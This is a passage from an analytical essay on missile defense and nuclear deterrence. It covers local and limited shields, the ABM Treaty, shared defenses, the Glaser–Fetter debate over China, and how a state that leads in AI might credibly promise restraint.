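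Governments could reduce this danger by testing defenses against realistic decoys and having an office outside the program report the results directly to national leaders. The American record supports doing this, since Lamb and Grego found that no system has yet stopped a single warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Such testing also has risks, because bad results might leak and invite an attack, and good results might alarm the rival.

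### Stronger local defenses, and accepting vulnerability

Preventing half of all small conflicts always saves more lives than preventing half the deaths in a catastrophe, because a conflict that never starts kills nobody directly and can't escalate. The difference is very small in the 1 in 1,000 case, but in the 1 in a million case preventing half the conflicts saves 21 times as many lives. This is the main argument for local defenses, such as border surveillance, short-range air defense and ships that can break a blockade, which make small attacks likely to fail without threatening the rival's ability to retaliate.

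Glaser and Fetter (2016) make a similar argument about China. They advise the United States to give up damage limitation, which combines disarming strikes with missile defense. In 2016 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, and they estimated that about 20 warheads would survive an American attack and reach the United States. That modest advantage was likely to shrink as China deployed more mobile missiles.

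In their view, the strategy would deter few attacks that conventional forces didn't already deter. American and Japanese forces could keep China from winning a major war against Japan, and Chinese leaders would still have to fear that such a war might turn nuclear. The strategy's dangers would outweigh its benefits, because China might use nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them, and the United States might feel pressure to strike before China dispersed its missiles.

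Glaser and Fetter also consider the reply, based on the stability–instability paradox, that these pressures are useful because China might otherwise think a conventional war was safe. They answer that a large war could grow out of a much smaller confrontation that nobody expected to escalate. In that case, the pressures would not deter the first incident but would still make the later war more likely to turn nuclear.

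Taiwan is their exception, because China can plausibly imagine a successful invasion, which weakens conventional deterrence there. They still reject damage limitation for Taiwan, partly because they consider the island a secondary American interest and a core Chinese one. A government that valued Taiwan more could accept the rest of their analysis and still favor damage limitation.

Green and Long argue, against Glaser and Fetter, that if China starts a confrontation, it will be over an interest so important that the conventional balance doesn't deter it. The outcome would then depend on which side will run more nuclear risk, and even an uncertain ability to limit damage could help the United States. In the same exchange, Matthew Kroenig adds that saving millions of American lives would be worthwhile however great the total damage. Glaser and Fetter reply that this benefit has to be multiplied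 by the small chance of a nuclear war, and that trying to limit damage would also make that war more likely.

Advocates of missile defense object to accepting vulnerability at all. NIPP (2026) argues that Americans need protection from coercive nuclear threats as well as attacks, and that calling defenses "destabilizing" is an outdated Cold War habit. If vulnerability causes small conflicts, as Kapur argues it does in South Asia, defending the victim might reduce *r*.

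How much it reduces *r* depends on how much damage would remain. A government that could still lose tens of millions of people wouldn't become much harder to coerce, so the argument is strongest when the opposing arsenal is small. China's arsenal has grown since 2016 to more than 600 warheads, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). That growth makes Glaser and Fetter's technical case stronger than it was then.

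Local defenses have problems too. Israel's enemies may have learned from Iron Dome that they could fire more rockets without provoking an invasion. Rivals may also doubt that a defense is local. Green and Long write that THAAD does not threaten China's strategic arsenal, yet Beijing still took it as a sign of hostile intentions.

### Shields built only for small or accidental strikes

A small shield could stop a few missiles launched by mistake or without authority, while leaving Russia and China sure that they could retaliate. It would add protection that deterrence by punishment can't, because threats don't prevent accidents. The first few interceptions also matter most. Glaser and Fetter note that one nuclear explosion on an American city is far worse than none, and that ten are far worse than one.

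Limited missile defenses have a precedent. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, a program to defend against accidental and limited launches, which the Clinton administration ended in 1993. The United States' 44 current interceptors are meant to stop a small attack, chiefly by North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Misguided “Golden Dome” Gambit* (2025) explains that President Trump's order broke with longstanding policy by also seeking to defend against attacks from other nuclear powers.

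A shield of this size could still help a state that strikes first, and its owner could later expand it. A limited shield would work against the same states that Powell's model of American intervention covers. It therefore does little to provoke Russia but may do a lot to embolden its owner against North Korea. A shield that works only against accidents should not embolden anyone.

### The ABM Treaty and what could replace it

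The 1972 ABM Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned nationwide missile defenses and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The United States built its site in North Dakota and shut it within months of completing it. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow.

The treaty was based on the idea that if neither side could protect its cities, neither would need extra warheads to get through the other's defenses, and neither could expect to survive retaliation if it struck first. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, saying the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states.

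The treaty didn't stop the buildup of offensive weapons, since the Soviet strategic arsenal eventually exceeded 10,000 warheads. The buildup might have been larger without the treaty, but nobody can check that. The numerical limit would be easy to meet now, because today's 44 interceptors are well under the 100 that the treaty allowed at one site. However, the treaty's ban on defending the whole country would rule out their present use.

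A new version would be harder to negotiate and to verify. Inspections and satellite images can show how many interceptors and large radars a country has, but not how good its software is. A limit on numbers would still help, because 44 interceptors can't stop 500 warheads, however good the software. China would also have to join, and it has little reason to accept equal limits when the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads.

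Some analysts think the shield could get the parties to negotiate. Chatham House's *Trump’s Golden Dome plan threatens to fuel a new arms race* (2025) recommends using the plan as leverage for arms control. NDU Press' *WMD* (2025) expects either a very expensive arms race or a three-way agreement. This approach has some precedent, since the Nixon administration justified its own missile defense program partly as a bargaining chip for the 1972 talks. But the program is useful as leverage only if the president is willing to trade it, and a president who has promised to protect the whole country may not be.

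Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and agreed that nuclear war must never be fought. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

### Sharing a defense, or letting the rival see it

If one-sided shields cause the most trouble, the owner could give its rival the same protection. President Reagan proposed this for his missile defense program and repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986. Gorbachev said he couldn't take it seriously when the United States wouldn't even share milking machines. His doubt was reasonable, because a defender that handed over its software would also show its opponent how to defeat the shield.

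Equal shields wouldn't remove every danger either. In Powell's equations, two protected states let a crisis run further, although fewer people die on average.

Sharing information is less ambitious. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint center in Moscow where officers from both countries would watch for missile launches together, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack, but it never opened. Such a center would mainly reduce ε, without weakening either side's ability to retaliate.

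Cyber defense is the one area where sharing already works, because repairing widely used software also protects users in rival countries. A government that put such repairs ahead of private defenses for its own networks would reduce everyone's losses. It would also close security holes that its own spies use, which is why intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret.

### Promises by a state that leads in AI

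If one state got far ahead in AI, its rivals might attack before it could build a working shield or find their hidden missiles. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could avoid such an attack by committing not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made threatening them easy.

Ordinary signals of restraint work poorly because an aggressive state gains more from avoiding an early attack than a restrained one does, since it gets the chance to dominate later. It would therefore make any upfront sacrifice that a restrained state would make. A public promise is better because breaking it carries a penalty, but the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government, a loss of reputation worth 20 won't stop it. The next president may also want different things from the one who promised.

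One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave. This would take little effort, but developers can't yet make models follow such documents reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model could retrain it. A stronger proposal is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, as a kind of deposit. It would use the chips remotely, and that country could destroy them if the United States broke its word.

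The proposal closest to missile defense is the "active shield," a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. Rivals would need proof that the lock was real and that no unlocked weapons existed elsewhere. The system would also have to detect attacks reliably even if either side tried to fool it. A simpler lock, such as one that disables a weapon outside a set area, would be easier to check because it depends only on the weapon's location.

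The same idea could reduce emboldenment. A missile shield that shut down whenever its owner struck first would protect against unprovoked or accidental attacks, but not against retaliation if the owner started a war. This would suit a state content with the status quo and constrain one with unsettled claims. But both sides would have to trust whoever decided which of them had struck first. A rival could also fake a first strike by the owner to switch the shield off. And a government under missile attack would have a strong incentive to override the shutdown, whoever had fired first.

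Weaker promises may still be worth making. Rivals don't know whether AI will ever allow a disarming strike, or whether the United States would carry one out. Attacking a nuclear power is so dangerous that a modest increase in rivals' confidence that they won't be disarmed might be enough to keep them from doing it.
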